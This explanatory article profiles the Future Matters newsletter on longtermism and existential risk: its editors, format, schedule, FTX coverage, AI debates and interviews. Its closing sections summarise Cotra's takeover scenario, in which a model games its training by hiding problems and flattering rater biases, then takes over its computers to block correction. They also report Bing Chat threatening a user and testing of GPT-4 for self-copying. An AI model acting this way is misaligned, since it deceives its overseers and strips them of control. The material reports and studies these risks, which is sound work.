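# Future Matters: a newsletter and podcast on longtermism and existential risk, 2022–2023

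## What Future Matters was and how an issue was made

Future Matters was a newsletter and podcast about longtermism and existential risk. Its two editors, Matthew van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, published nine issues, numbered 0 to 8, between 22 March 2022 and 21 March 2023. Issues summarised recent research, shared news and job openings, and ended with an interview. They were free to read on the newsletter platform Substack and on the EA Forum. Other organisations also use the name Future Matters.

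Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *The case for caring about the year 3000*, the journalist Dylan Matthews argued that if consequences are part of what makes an action good or bad, then most of its goodness or badness will come from its effects hundreds or thousands of years from now. This claim is stronger than the definition because it makes the far future the main consideration, not just one priority among several. The editors also used the stronger version in issue #0 of Future Matters, taking their wording from the doctoral thesis of their first interviewee, the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He held that what matters most, in expectation, is our effect on the path our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years.

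An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. A tyranny that nobody could end would count, even if everyone survived it. Much of the thinking about longtermism and existential risk has come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord co-founded the movement, according to AIGI's profile *Dr Toby Ord*. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the movement's main discussion site, the EA Forum, where every issue of Future Matters appeared in full.

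### The editors

Both men had worked for people who wrote the movement's best-known books. Van der Merwe first came across effective altruism when Ord gave a talk at his high school, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gave him careers advice. He studied philosophy at Cambridge, pledged a tenth of his income to effective charities and went into finance to have more to give. He was an equities analyst researching cement companies, according to GovAI's page *Matthew van der Merwe*. In 2017 he decided he could do more good in some way other than giving money away. He considered the civil service, then spent two years as researcher and project manager on Ord's *The Precipice*, a book about existential risk. He then became research assistant to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

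Stafforini, who names Buenos Aires as his native city in *Pablo Stafforini*, met Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill while studying at Oxford. He recalls on his site that he became MacAskill's research assistant and did much of the background research for *Doing Good Better*. He also had experience writing short reference entries. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* (2021) explained that he had a grant to write the wiki's first articles and began with about 150 one-sentence entries. In the comments on that post, he mentioned that he had edited Wikipedia for 17 years.

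His other pastime was forecasting. He ranked 14th on the leaderboard of the prediction site Metaculus when he described his routine to Jungwon, an interviewer interested in how forecasters reason. He received an email alert for each new question, turned it into a scheduled task with a keystroke, and gave it a few minutes when it came up. He and van der Merwe would later gather material in a similar way, although he also told Jungwon that he did not follow the news.

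The editors were insiders who often wrote about people they knew. Issue #2 summarised a paper Bostrom co-wrote, #5 MacAskill's new book and #6 an essay by Ord. In each case, one of the two editors was presenting work by someone he had worked for.

### From scanning to publication

In their closing statement on Future Matters, the editors say they found material for each issue by scanning Twitter lists, EA News, email alerts and other sources, then read and summarised it. This took up much of their time. Formatting and publishing each issue was also slow, but they managed to hand all of that work to an assistant.

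The first issue, for example, has fifteen research items, including Forum posts, a journal article on decision theory, a YouGov poll of Britons about human extinction and an email to the economist Tyler Cowen. Three of the fifteen are by Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy. Searching one movement's channels tends to turn up that movement's favourite authors, and the editors did not claim to survey the wider literature.

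A typical early summary is one dense paragraph that names the author and title, states the main claim, goes through the reasons in order and sometimes closes with the editors' own verdict. The longest, on Fin Moorhouse's profile of space governance, has seven bullet points. The editors took some of their best criticism from the comments below the posts they summarised. In #1, they summarised Buck Shlegeris's argument that, if AI improves gradually, companies will have commercial reasons to make it behave well. They then included a commenter's objection that companies will have stronger reasons to hide the problems.

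They occasionally added work of their own. After summarising an analysis of longtermist funding, also in #1, they opened a Metaculus question on whether the Future Fund, the FTX Foundation's new grantmaking programme, would give more to longtermist causes in 2022 than Open Philanthropy would. Forecasters put the chance at 75% when the issue went out.

News came after the research, and the interview came last. The nine news items in #0 are mostly vacancies, prizes and new sources of funding, listed with any deadlines. Several issues opened with a quotation about the future or the minds that might exist in it. The quotation was from Emerson in #0, John Stuart Mill in #1, and Darwin in van der Merwe and Stafforini's *#6*. Darwin found it intolerable that all sentient beings should end in annihilation after such slow progress.

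The layout loosened as the volume of material grew. Van der Merwe and Stafforini's podcast feed for *Future Matters*, which lists the contents of most issues by the minute, shows the changes. A section headed "Other research" appears in #4. In #6, 22 summaries with their own entries precede a block of "One-line summaries" that runs for almost seven minutes, and #7 has a shorter block of the same kind. The last issue, *#8*, reorganized the format. It opens with two themes treated at length, followed by nearly forty items, most of them a sentence long, and then separate lists of news, opportunities, audio and video, and other newsletters. One entry consists of a title and its conclusion, "we are extremely unprepared". In the podcast, summaries in #5 average about 37 seconds, and those in the main list of #8 about 14.

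Short entries let the editors point to far more work, but left little room for the objections and second thoughts that had made the early paragraphs worth reading. Readers who wanted to know whether an argument was sound now had to open the link.

The editors also changed how they described the project. In the podcast notes, they promised a conversation with a "prominent longtermist" through #4 and with a "prominent researcher" from #5. They had summarised the essay *Against "longtermist" as an identity* in #2, though there is no evidence that it prompted the change.

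The acknowledgements credit Thomas Moynihan with finding the Emerson quotation and Tereza Flídrová with helping on the logo. In #1, the editors thanked Moorhouse for technical advice and assistance and Leonardo Picón for general assistance. They thanked Picón again in #8, along with Lyl Macalalad, for editorial assistance. Picón may be the unnamed assistant mentioned in the closing statement. No funder has been identified. The acknowledgements in #0, #1 and #8 and the closing statement mention no donor or grant, and Reletter's directory listing for *Future Matters* shows only free issues on Substack.

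### Two summaries up close

The short item on war in #0 covers *How likely is World War III?*, the second post in a three-part series on conflict between great powers by the researcher Stephen Clare. Clare, in *Stephen Clare*, lists earlier work on MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* and posts at Founders Pledge and the UN Development Programme. The editors open by saying that Clare was trying to estimate how probable such a conflict is this century and how bad it would be. In the next sentence they give his answers, which they call tentative. He put the chance of a confrontation between great powers by 2100 at 45%, of a war much worse than the Second World War at 8%, and of a war that causes human extinction at 1%.

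If the worse outcomes are all cases of great-power conflict, these figures imply that such a conflict would have slightly less than a one-in-five chance of becoming much worse than the Second World War and about a one-in-45 chance of ending in extinction. The editors did not calculate these odds. In their last sentence, they warned that some of Clare's key sources rely on the Correlates of War dataset, a record of past wars, which they considered less informative about long-run trends than people generally assume. They referred readers to a comment by Ben Garfinkel for details.

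The warning is useful, since a reader who remembers only the three percentages will think they are more reliable than they are. But it is incomplete, because the editors did not say which of the three figures depends most on the data, or whether better data would raise or lower them. Past wars are least informative about extinction, as none of them came close to causing it.

The first summary in van der Merwe and Stafforini's *#1* is closer to an argument. In *"Long-termism" vs. "existential risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander had worried that "longtermism" is a worse brand than "existential risk", though perhaps not a worse philosophy. It is much easier to get people to care about powerful AI by telling them that it might kill them and everyone they know than by talking about its effects on people in the distant future.

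The editors granted that the worry was valid but doubted that it favoured "existential risk" as much as Alexander thought. They pointed out that existential risks are by definition risks to humanity's *long-term* potential. On their reading, both terms therefore express the thought that most of what matters lies in the far future, with "existential risk" framing it in terms of potential and threats to it, and "longtermism" in terms of value and the duties it creates. They suggested that Alexander's preferred term sounds more urgent because the threats are mostly near at hand, even though the value they threaten is mostly far off.

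This account of the concepts is right, but it is weaker as a reply to Alexander. In a footnote to the Substack text, the editors wrote that he was perhaps using "existential risk" to mean only the risk of human extinction. If so, their point about the definition does not apply to him, because people can fear extinction for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to die. The editors had already summarised an argument of that kind in #0, where Neel Nanda held that nobody needs to accept longtermism to put existential risk first. It is enough to believe that AI has at least a 1% chance, or biotechnology a 0.1% chance, of causing human extinction within our lifetimes.

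### Versions, voices and complaints about length

The Forum version of each issue contained the complete text. The podcast covered the same material, including the interview, and the editors made it with text-to-speech software. Van der Merwe and Stafforini also ran a companion feed, *Future Matters Reader*, with audio versions of most of the writings that the newsletter summarised. The newsletter had a Spanish edition, which the podcast notes link to from #6 onward. They released an audio counterpart to that edition, *Future Matters en español*, which has three episodes.

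Readers of #0 influenced this arrangement. Several of the twenty comments on the issue's Forum post are simply thanks, including one from a reader who found it hard to keep track of so much research and so many job openings. Another reader was glad the newsletter existed but thought it was too long, doubted they would finish future issues, and said they might unsubscribe. Someone else agreed and had decided not to subscribe after seeing the length.

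The editors first considered publishing more often. They then cut the interview from the Substack version, which would shorten it to about 2,500 words, compared with about 4,000 on the Forum. The critic welcomed the change and asked for a link with the interviewee's name and topic. From issue #1 on, Substack subscribers had to go to the Forum for the interview.

People also commented on the synthetic voice. One listener recognised it from internet memes, found it distracting at first and suggested separate voices for interviewer and guest. The editors replied that they had planned to do this, but their software would not mix British and American voices, and they liked only one male voice of each kind. They had assumed the voices should be male because they were male themselves, but on reflection they were less sure. Another reader suggested YouTube, where viewers can see a speaker's face.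 The editors answered that there were no expressions to see because a computer was reading the text.

### A "monthly" newsletter

The editors wrote that they collected research "each month", and the EA Forum's *Future Matters* entry calls the publication monthly. The podcast feed gives the actual dates. The reading times below come from the Forum and cover the full text, including the interview.

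| Issue | Date in the podcast feed | Days since previous issue | Reading time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| #0 | 22 March 2022 | – | 15 |
| #1 | 23 April 2022 | 32 | 15 |
| #2 | 28 May 2022 | 35 | 12 |
| #3 | 4 July 2022 | 37 | 19 |
| #4 | 7 August 2022 | 34 | 17 |
| #5 | 13 September 2022 | 37 | 18 |
| #6 | 30 December 2022 | 108 | 21 |
| #7 | 3 February 2023 | 35 | 17 |
| #8 | 21 March 2023 | 46 | 24 |

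Issues usually came out closer to five weeks apart than four. The entries were brief, but issues could still be long; #8 was the longest, though its interview takes up more than half of the 42-minute podcast. A strictly monthly newsletter would have reached thirteen issues by the date of #8.

Most of the shortfall comes from a single gap of three and a half months in the autumn of 2022. FTX collapsed midway through the gap, in November, and the Future Fund collapsed with it. The newsletter returned on 30 December. That issue opened with a message to readers, and its title began with "FTX collapse".

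## What the newsletter reported, and how AI came to dominate it

AI was a minor subject in the first three issues of Future Matters and the main subject in the last three. The table covers the works the editors summarised individually. It leaves out news, interviews and the one-line entries in #4, #6 and #7, but includes the short entries in #8, which make up most of that issue's summaries. A work counts as AI if the editors' summary is mainly about AI progress, effects, risks or governance, or about whether AI systems could be conscious.

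| Issue | Works summarised | About AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| #0 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| #1 | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| #2 | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| #3 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| #4 | 14 | 8 | 57% |
| #5 | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| #6 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| #7 | 13 | 10 | 77% |
| #8 | 46 | 29 | 63% |

*Future Matters #8* (Pablo and matthew.vandermerwe, 2023), the last issue, summarised six works at some length and 40 in brief. These counts come from the Forum copy, which carries the editors' usernames.

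A video in #4 and two entries in #8, all tied to Karnofsky's "most important century" series, are hard to classify. Karnofsky thinks this century could be decisive largely because of AI, but the editors' summaries of these pieces are not mainly about AI. Counting them as AI pieces would raise AI's share to 9 of 14 in #4 and 31 of 46 in #8.

AI's share jumped in the summer of 2022, fell by half in #5 and then recovered. Part of the later rise is due to Karnofsky, who wrote seven of the 22 AI works summarised in #6 and #7.

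In their closing statement on Future Matters, the editors wrote that over the year AI content "began to dwarf other topics". They thought the pace of AI progress and the recklessness of some AI companies justified the change. The count confirms that AI's share grew, although "dwarf" is a strong word for a share of about 63% across the last three issues. The last issue still has 17 works on other subjects, more than any of the first three, but most got only a sentence.

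### Volcanoes, wars and other subjects

The editors returned to some of these subjects several times. In #0, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised a post by Mike Cassidy and Lara Mani on the eruption of Hunga Tonga-Hunga Ha'apai, a submarine volcano in the South Pacific. Cassidy and Mani thought that humanity had been unprepared and that the volcano's remoteness had limited the damage. Future Matters #5 included their later warning about much larger eruptions. Super-eruptions happen about once every 14,000 years and are substantially more likely than dangerous asteroid impacts, yet governments spend far more on asteroids.

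The next summary in #5 dealt with what people would eat if a huge eruption, an asteroid impact or a nuclear war threw material into the stratosphere, blocking sunlight and ruining harvests. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as refuges on criteria including food and energy self-sufficiency. Australia, New Zealand and Iceland did particularly well.

The newsletter's coverage of climate change was mostly reassuring about the risk of extinction. Issue #2 reported an estimate by Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours that climate change has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity. Issue #5 covered a book-length report by John Halstead, who put the chance of more than 6°C of warming below 1%. Researchers had put it at 10% a few years earlier. Both men still thought climate change was harmful. Hilton wanted the world to do much more about it, but advised most people looking for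 the most useful career to work on something else.

The sharpest disagreement over numbers was about nuclear war. In October 2022 the physicist Max Tegmark estimated a 30% chance that Russia would launch a nuclear strike on Ukraine, an 80% chance that NATO would then respond with conventional force, and a 70% chance that this would escalate into all-out nuclear war, which gives about 17% overall. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in the next year at 16% (it did not), and the chance that the conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine at 10%, which gives 1.6%. In #6, van der Merwe and Stafforini praised both for making clear forecasts, without saying which they believed. Tegmark thought a first strike about twice as likely as Samotsvety did, but most of the tenfold gap comes from their estimates of what would happen next, and there is no precedent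 for a nuclear strike on a country whose allies could retaliate in kind.

Space governance came up in #0, #2 and #5. In *Outer space and the veil of ignorance*, Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews argued that countries should agree on binding rules now, while nobody knows who will profit from mining in space or have to clear up the debris. Fair rules are easier to accept before you know whether they will cost you money. The editors pointed out that the economist John Harsanyi had developed this way of thinking about fairness before the philosopher John Rawls, whom Ligor and Matthews credited.

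Biosecurity appeared throughout the run. Issue #2 covered the danger that biologists will post well-intentioned work, such as methods for synthesising viruses, on preprint servers where terrorists can read it. Issue #7 reported a plan to detect new outbreaks by sequencing genetic material in samples on a large scale. The plan would first require lower costs and an answer to privacy concerns.

The newsletter also covered philosophy, including Karnofsky's imaginary dialogue on whether creating an extra life is as good as preventing a death. The editors called the dialogue one of the best popular introductions to population ethics, the study of how to value outcomes in which different people exist.

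### The Future Fund and FTX

The longest-running story outside AI was about funding from the FTX Foundation. Most of the Foundation's money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Three of the nine news items in #0 were about the Foundation's new Future Fund, run by Beckstead, whom the issue also interviewed. The Fund aimed to give away at least $100 million in 2022, which would roughly double the money available for longtermist projects. It was also offering $5,000 for each project idea it adopted, and budgets of $250,000 to a few million dollars for independent grantmakers to distribute.

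In #1, the editors summarised Rhys Lindmark's estimate of how much the Future Fund would change longtermist funding. Open Philanthropy had been making about 80% of all longtermist grants. If it gave $200 million in 2022, other existing funders would give about $50 million, and the Future Fund's minimum of $100 million would make up a little under 30% of the new total. On these assumptions, the Future Fund would have to give more than twice its minimum to overtake Open Philanthropy. Even so, forecasters on the editors' Metaculus question put the chance of that at 75% in April 2022.

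In July, van der Merwe and Stafforini reported in #3 that the Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million in four months. That was more than two and a half times the $51.5 million that Open Philanthropy was known to have given to longtermist causes since January. The editors thought these figures suggested that the forecast would prove correct, but warned in a footnote that much of Open Philanthropy's spending might be missing because of delays in the data.

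The editors also reported worries about the new wealth. In #1, they picked out George Rosenfeld's post as the strongest of several critical ones. Rosenfeld thought that lavish spending made the movement look self-serving, and that people who could easily get money from it would find it harder to criticise the movement. In #2, MacAskill, who was on the Future Fund's team, in effect replied that the movement should worry at least as much about being too cautious. These arguments were all about how to spend the money, and the editors summarised nobody who asked whether its source was sound.

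FTX collapsed in November 2022, while the newsletter was on its autumn break. In the message that opened #6, the editors called the collapse the most significant development of the hiatus and said they were "shocked and saddened". They wrote that "fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable", condemned the conduct "unequivocally", and supported efforts to investigate and prosecute any crimes. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

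Despite the clear condemnation, #6 gave FTX little coverage. None of its 22 longer summaries is about FTX. In the news section of the Forum version, van der Merwe and Stafforini linked to a podcast episode on the collapse and to FTX's announcement of a process for voluntarily returning payments, with a Forum post explaining it. The opening message did not mention the Future Fund, which the newsletter had followed since its first issue, or the Metaculus question.

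How that question resolved is unconfirmed. The Future Fund's early lead makes "yes" plausible, but the answer may depend on whether grants it promised but never paid counted as giving.

### The dispute over "AGI ruin"

Issue #3, published in July 2022, was the first in which AI took up most of the summaries. Its central story was *AGI ruin: a list of lethalities*, a long post by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky, one of the earliest advocates of work on AI safety, thought humanity was doomed because it would not solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

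The editors divided Yudkowsky's case into three parts. The first covers general difficulties with AGI: people have to solve alignment within a time limit and on the first try, because nobody could try again after a failure with a sufficiently powerful system. The second covers technical problems with deep learning, the method behind current AI. The third concerns the other researchers in the field, who in his view all misunderstood the challenge and had no approach with any hope of working. The editors also wrote that MIRI had "pretty much given up" on solving alignment, then added a correction from Rob Bensinger, who said that MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk.

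Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted much of this. He agreed that catastrophically dangerous AI could arrive soon and without warning, that many safety researchers were not working on the important problems, that no current approach would work without major improvement, and that humanity had failed at easier coordination problems. But he thought Yudkowsky was wrong about how research makes progress, and that he kept concluding that a problem had no solution when he had shown only that it had no easy one.

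The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether researchers will be able to improve their methods on weaker systems before they face a dangerous one. If they can, the poor state of the methods in 2022 is a reason to work harder. Yudkowsky's pessimism is much easier to defend if researchers can learn little about the dangerous system from the weaker ones. The dispute is still open in December 2026 because alignment methods remain imperfect and the catastrophe Yudkowsky predicted has not happened.

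In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel argued that people deferred to Yudkowsky more than his record justified, and listed dramatic forecasts Yudkowsky had made about technology that turned out wrong or looked overconfident in hindsight. The editors broadly agreed and suspected that a more systematic review would support Garfinkel, though they also found some of the objections to his method plausible.

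They were right to hesitate, because a track record has to include someone's hits as well as their striking misses. Even a bad record would only be a reason not to take Yudkowsky's conclusion on trust. It would not affect his arguments about first tries and deep learning, and Christiano's reply is more useful for judging those.

### Forecasts and doubts

Other forecasts in the newsletter were grim but put the chance of disaster much lower. In #4, Future Matters covered a report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy on how AI companies could lose control of their systems if they raced ahead without proper precautions. She put the overall chance of doom from AI at about 25%. Samotsvety, in #5, gave a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe through AI takeover by 2100. The median respondent in Katja Grace's 2022 survey of machine learning researchers gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have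 extremely bad long-run consequences, the same as in 2016. But the editors reported in #8 that the proportion of researchers who thought such outcomes at least 50% likely had risen from 3% to 9%.

Forecasters were coming to expect powerful AI sooner. Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, from 2050 to 2040. This was partly because she now thought a less capable system would be enough, one that could automate most AI research and so speed up its own improvement. In September 2022, Samotsvety was reported as giving a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. The following February, the reported figure was 50% by 2041. Samotsvety also gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026. As of December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still cannot do roughly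 all the cognitive work people do.

The newsletter also covered sceptics, such as Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman in #6. They questioned the usual picture of a contest between humans and AI, and instead expected one between AIs with long-term goals and humans helped by AIs with short-term goals. They argued that AI's advantage over people should be greatest in short-term tasks, so humans with such helpers might do well against an AI that planned far ahead. This depends on building capable helpers whose goals stay short-term, and Barak and Edelman wanted researchers to concentrate on that.

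Issue #7 covered an economic objection from Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish. They pointed out that people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. If investors expected transformative AI within a few decades, real interest rates should be much higher than they were. Either investors or AI forecasters were therefore wrong about the dates.

### Bing Chat and the AI companies

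Issue #8 opened with its longest item, on Bing Chat, a chatbot that Microsoft had added to its search engine in a partnership with OpenAI. The chatbot told Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* that it loved him and described violent fantasies. Evan Hubinger collected other examples in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, including one in which the chatbot found a user's tweets about it and threatened revenge. The journalist Kahn (2023) reported in *ChatGPT's inaccuracies are causing real harm* that Microsoft had to limit conversations with Bing Chat.

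According to van der Merwe and Stafforini's summary, Karnofsky thought the chatbot was acting out stories and characters from the text it had learned from, and he did not take these threats as evidence of dangerous goals. He worried instead about Microsoft's behaviour. Most routes to an AI catastrophe require both a dangerously misaligned system and a company that releases it anyway. Bing Chat was weak evidence about misalignment, but it showed how readily companies competing for customers would release products they barely understood.

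Hubinger's title and Karnofsky's explanation are compatible if "misaligned" refers to behaviour. A chatbot that threatens its users is plainly not doing what Microsoft wanted, whatever the cause. But examples of alarming conversations cannot show, without further argument, that the system has hostile aims of its own.

The philosopher Robert Long applied similar caution to the chatbot's claims about its feelings. When a person says they are in pain, we usually have good reason to believe them. A parrot that says "I am sentient" gives us no such reason, but we have other evidence that parrots probably are sentient. Long hoped that researchers could find other evidence about AI systems too, though whether they are sentient remains unresolved in 2026. The editors had followed the question since #0, where the first summary was of Amanda Askell's views on AI consciousness. They returned to it in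 #3, after the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's language model LaMDA should be considered a person, and agreed with Bostrom that it was "astonishing how neglected this issue still is".

The same issue described how three AI developers were thinking about safety. Anthropic said in a company statement that it did not know whether aligning very powerful AI would be easy, enormously difficult or effectively impossible, so it was pursuing several lines of research at once. If the problem turned out to be impossible, Anthropic wanted to find out in time to slow down AI development. For OpenAI, the source was an essay by its chief executive, Sam Altman. The editors called it "more high-level" and recommended Scott Alexander's criticism of it. For DeepMind, they linked to a presentation by Victoria Krakovna on her team's thinking, noting that it did not necessarily represent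 the company's views.

The summary properly explained only Anthropic's position, so readers could not compare the three from it alone. They also could not tell whether the companies would act on what they had written. In the previous issue, the editors had summarised Lizka Vaintrob's warning about "safety-washing", in which AI companies exaggerate their commitment to safety as polluters exaggerate their concern for the environment. Vaintrob proposed common standards, with trustworthy audits to check whether companies met them.

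The news section of #8 reported an early example of outside testing. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave Christiano's Alignment Research Center an early version to assess whether the model might copy itself and gather resources without human help. As of December 2026, GPT-4 is long out of date, and the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which owns DeepMind.

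## The nine interviews

The editors usually interviewed guests about something they had recently published. Like van der Merwe, four of the nine guests (Beckstead, Snodin, Long and Finnveden) worked or had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Three of the last four guests interviewed worked at Open Philanthropy. None of the nine argued against longtermism, although Grace challenged the usual case for fearing AI.

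| Issue | Guest | Employer or university | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| #0 | Nick Beckstead | FTX Foundation | Longtermism and the Future Fund |
| #1 | Petra Kosonen | University of Oxford | Ignoring tiny probabilities |
| #2 | Ben Snodin | Rethink Priorities | Nanotechnology strategy |
| #3 | Robert Long | Future of Humanity Institute | AI sentience |
| #4 | John Halstead | Forethought Foundation | Climate change |
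| #5 | Ajeya Cotra | Open Philanthropy | AI takeover |
| #6 | Katja Grace | AI Impacts | Weak points in the case for AI risk |
| #7 | Lukas Finnveden | Open Philanthropy | AGI and lock-in |
| #8 | Tom Davidson | Open Philanthropy | AI takeoff |

### Longtermism and tiny probabilities

Beckstead told Future Matters that he came to longtermism through the utilitarians Peter Singer and John Stuart Mill, and then Bostrom's essay *Astronomical Waste*, which struck him as "kinda crazy but could be right". In the decade since his thesis, he had become more confident that AI would shape the long-term future, partly because nobody had strongly refuted the idea. He had also become less sure of utilitarianism, which has problems dealing with infinities. He wanted the Future Fund to test new ways of giving money away at a large enough scale to show whether they worked, but FTX collapsed about eight months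 later.

In Future Matters #1, Kosonen argued that probability discounting, the practice of ignoring tiny probabilities when making decisions, does not undermine longtermism. Longtermists often recommend acting on a small chance of affecting an enormous future, and one objection is that people should ignore chances that small.

The usual reason for discounting is a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging. A stranger offers to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the seventh dimension if you hand over a little money. Suppose you think there is a one-in-a-trillion chance he can deliver. If you weigh each outcome by its probability, you should pay for any promise worth more than a trillion times what you give him. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more. Discounting lets you treat the chance as zero and keep your money. You could also justify keeping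 it by holding that there is a limit to how good any outcome can be.

Proposals for how small a probability must be before it can be ignored vary widely. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because reasonable people usually ignore that chance. Condorcet, a mathematician of the same period, gave a similar reason for a threshold of one in 144,768. The contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton proposed one in 2 quadrillion, 200 billion times smaller than Buffon's figure, and thought that reasonable people could choose different thresholds.

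The simplest version, which Kosonen called naive discounting, ignores every outcome whose probability is below the threshold. It also fails when outcomes are described in enough detail, because every one of them then becomes too improbable to count. And it treats a lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a prize as no better than a ticket with no chance. Two alternatives matter for longtermism. Tail discounting ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst and ignores the improbable ones at both ends, but people who follow it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. State discounting ignores improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, and some versions lead people to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

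Kosonen then considered three arguments against longtermism as applied to reducing existential risk. The first is that existential risks are too improbable to matter. She replied that published estimates are far above any reasonable threshold. Ord put the total risk over the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from unaligned AI and one in 30 from engineered pandemics. Even a thousandth of Ord's total would exceed Buffon's threshold. Naive discounting can still dismiss these risks, because the chance of a catastrophic pandemic in any given hour, such as 13:00 to 14:00 on 4 January 2055, is tiny. Tail discounting avoids this problem as long as outcomes better than extinction and outcomes worse than extinction are both likely enough to keep extinction away from either end of the ranking.

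The second argument is that the future looks much smaller once we ignore unlikely possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen answered that enough people would probably still live more than a hundred years from now, even on the fairly conservative figures in *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill.

She thought the third argument was the strongest. Even if the risk is high and the future is vast, the chance that your actions will decide whether a catastrophe happens may be tiny. Under state discounting, you would ignore that chance. Kosonen replied by imagining an asteroid heading for Earth. Many defence systems could fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of hitting. With 100,000 independent systems and a one-in-20,000 chance for each, at least one would almost certainly hit. But if every operator applied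 Buffon's threshold, none would fire and the asteroid would strike.

A defender of state discounting could repair the theory by requiring each operator to consider what the others might do. But then donors and researchers should also consider one another, and Kosonen thought that the effective altruism movement as a whole could plausibly make a real difference to existential risk. If the theory can't be repaired, it leads to terrible decisions about the asteroid, which makes it much less plausible. Either way, she concluded, longtermists need not worry about the third argument.

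The reply works only if the movement's combined effect is large enough to matter. She considered this plausible but didn't argue for it in the interview. We know enough shots would stop her asteroid, but nobody knows how much a thousand more safety researchers would reduce AI risk.

The subject came up again in Future Matters #5, which summarised Gregory Lewis's examples of one-in-a-million risks that society takes seriously in areas such as aviation safety. In a comment on Lewis's post, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell added that a probability backed by good evidence, such as the chance of casting the deciding vote in an election, should count however small it is.

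### Nanotechnology, sentience and climate

In issue #2, Snodin described advanced nanotechnology as a powerful, general manufacturing technology in which tiny machines would build things by joining small molecules. His report gave it a 4–5% chance of arriving before 2040. He was not very worried about "grey goo", swarms of self-replicating robots that consume the biosphere, because they would be very hard to make and few people would want them. He still preferred that the technology not arrive sooner, because it is easier to speed up its development than to slow it down.

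Long studied whether AI systems could be sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure or pain. He thought the language models of 2022 were very unlikely to be sentient, with a chance perhaps below one in 10,000. He was cautious about their claims to be sentient, as he later was with Bing Chat, because GPT-3 had also agreed that it was secretly a tuna sandwich. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which Rodriguez conducted and summarised, he still considered such claims noisy evidence.

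Halstead struggled to put the chance of climate change directly causing an existential catastrophe above one in 100,000. According to economic models, 4°C of warming would cost about 5–10% of GDP in 2100, when he expected people to be several times richer than they are now. He wanted climate donors to support neglected low-carbon technologies, because innovation can make clean energy cheap everywhere without a global agreement. Germany's early spending on solar panels, for example, helped make solar power cheap worldwide.

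### Cotra and Grace on AI takeover

Cotra and Grace disagreed about how strong the case for an AI catastrophe is. Grace put the chance of doom at 7%, and Cotra put it at 25%. Cotra described a specific way AI could take over, while Grace doubted that the general argument for expecting a takeover was good enough.

In Cotra's scenario, an imaginary company called Magma trains a single model, Alex, to do the work of scientists. Magma first trains Alex to predict what happens next on a computer screen, then to imitate people doing tasks such as programming. Finally, Alex tries tasks itself, and people reward it according to how well they think it did. This last stage could take Alex beyond human ability, and Cotra thought it also introduced much of the danger.

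Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that AI takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, without pausing before those models could defeat humanity.
- This way of training keeps working as models grow, until they can advance science and technology on their own.
- Companies work on everyday safety, such as stopping a model from making toxic remarks or deleting files, but take only basic precautions against a takeover.

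She adopted the first and third assumptions to show what would happen without special precautions, so that people could discuss which precautions would help. She herself thought AI would probably develop more slowly than in the story, with different models specialising in different work.

If the three assumptions hold, Alex will learn to do what Cotra called "playing the training game". Magma wants Alex to do its work well, but its staff can reward only work they believe is good. When appearing to do a good job conflicts with doing one, Alex therefore learns to keep up the appearance. It might hide problems with a product that would lower its reward if its supervisors found out, or exploit their political biases to get a better rating. Cotra told Future Matters that this is not necessarily very dangerous, and shows only that the training will not reliably make Alex honest or obedient.

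The danger comes when Magma deploys Alex. Copies of Alex outnumber human scientists, work faster than them and build improved versions of themselves. Technology advances so quickly that people no longer understand why things are happening. They can still reward Alex, but only for broad results, such as whether the company made money that quarter. They have less control over Alex than they had in the laboratory, and Alex's actions now affect the outside world.

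Cotra argued that almost any goal would give Alex a reason to use this freedom to take over. If it wants reward, it can get the most by controlling the computers it runs on, since people will sometimes give it less than they should. If it has some other long-term goal, it tried hard in training because high rewards led to its deployment, and it then has a reason to stop people from interfering with its plans or using rewards to change its goals. Only a narrow, short-term goal would be safe. But an Alex that wanted only to sit in a chair for five minutes would stop being useful once it had done so, and Magma would keep training until it got a more useful model.

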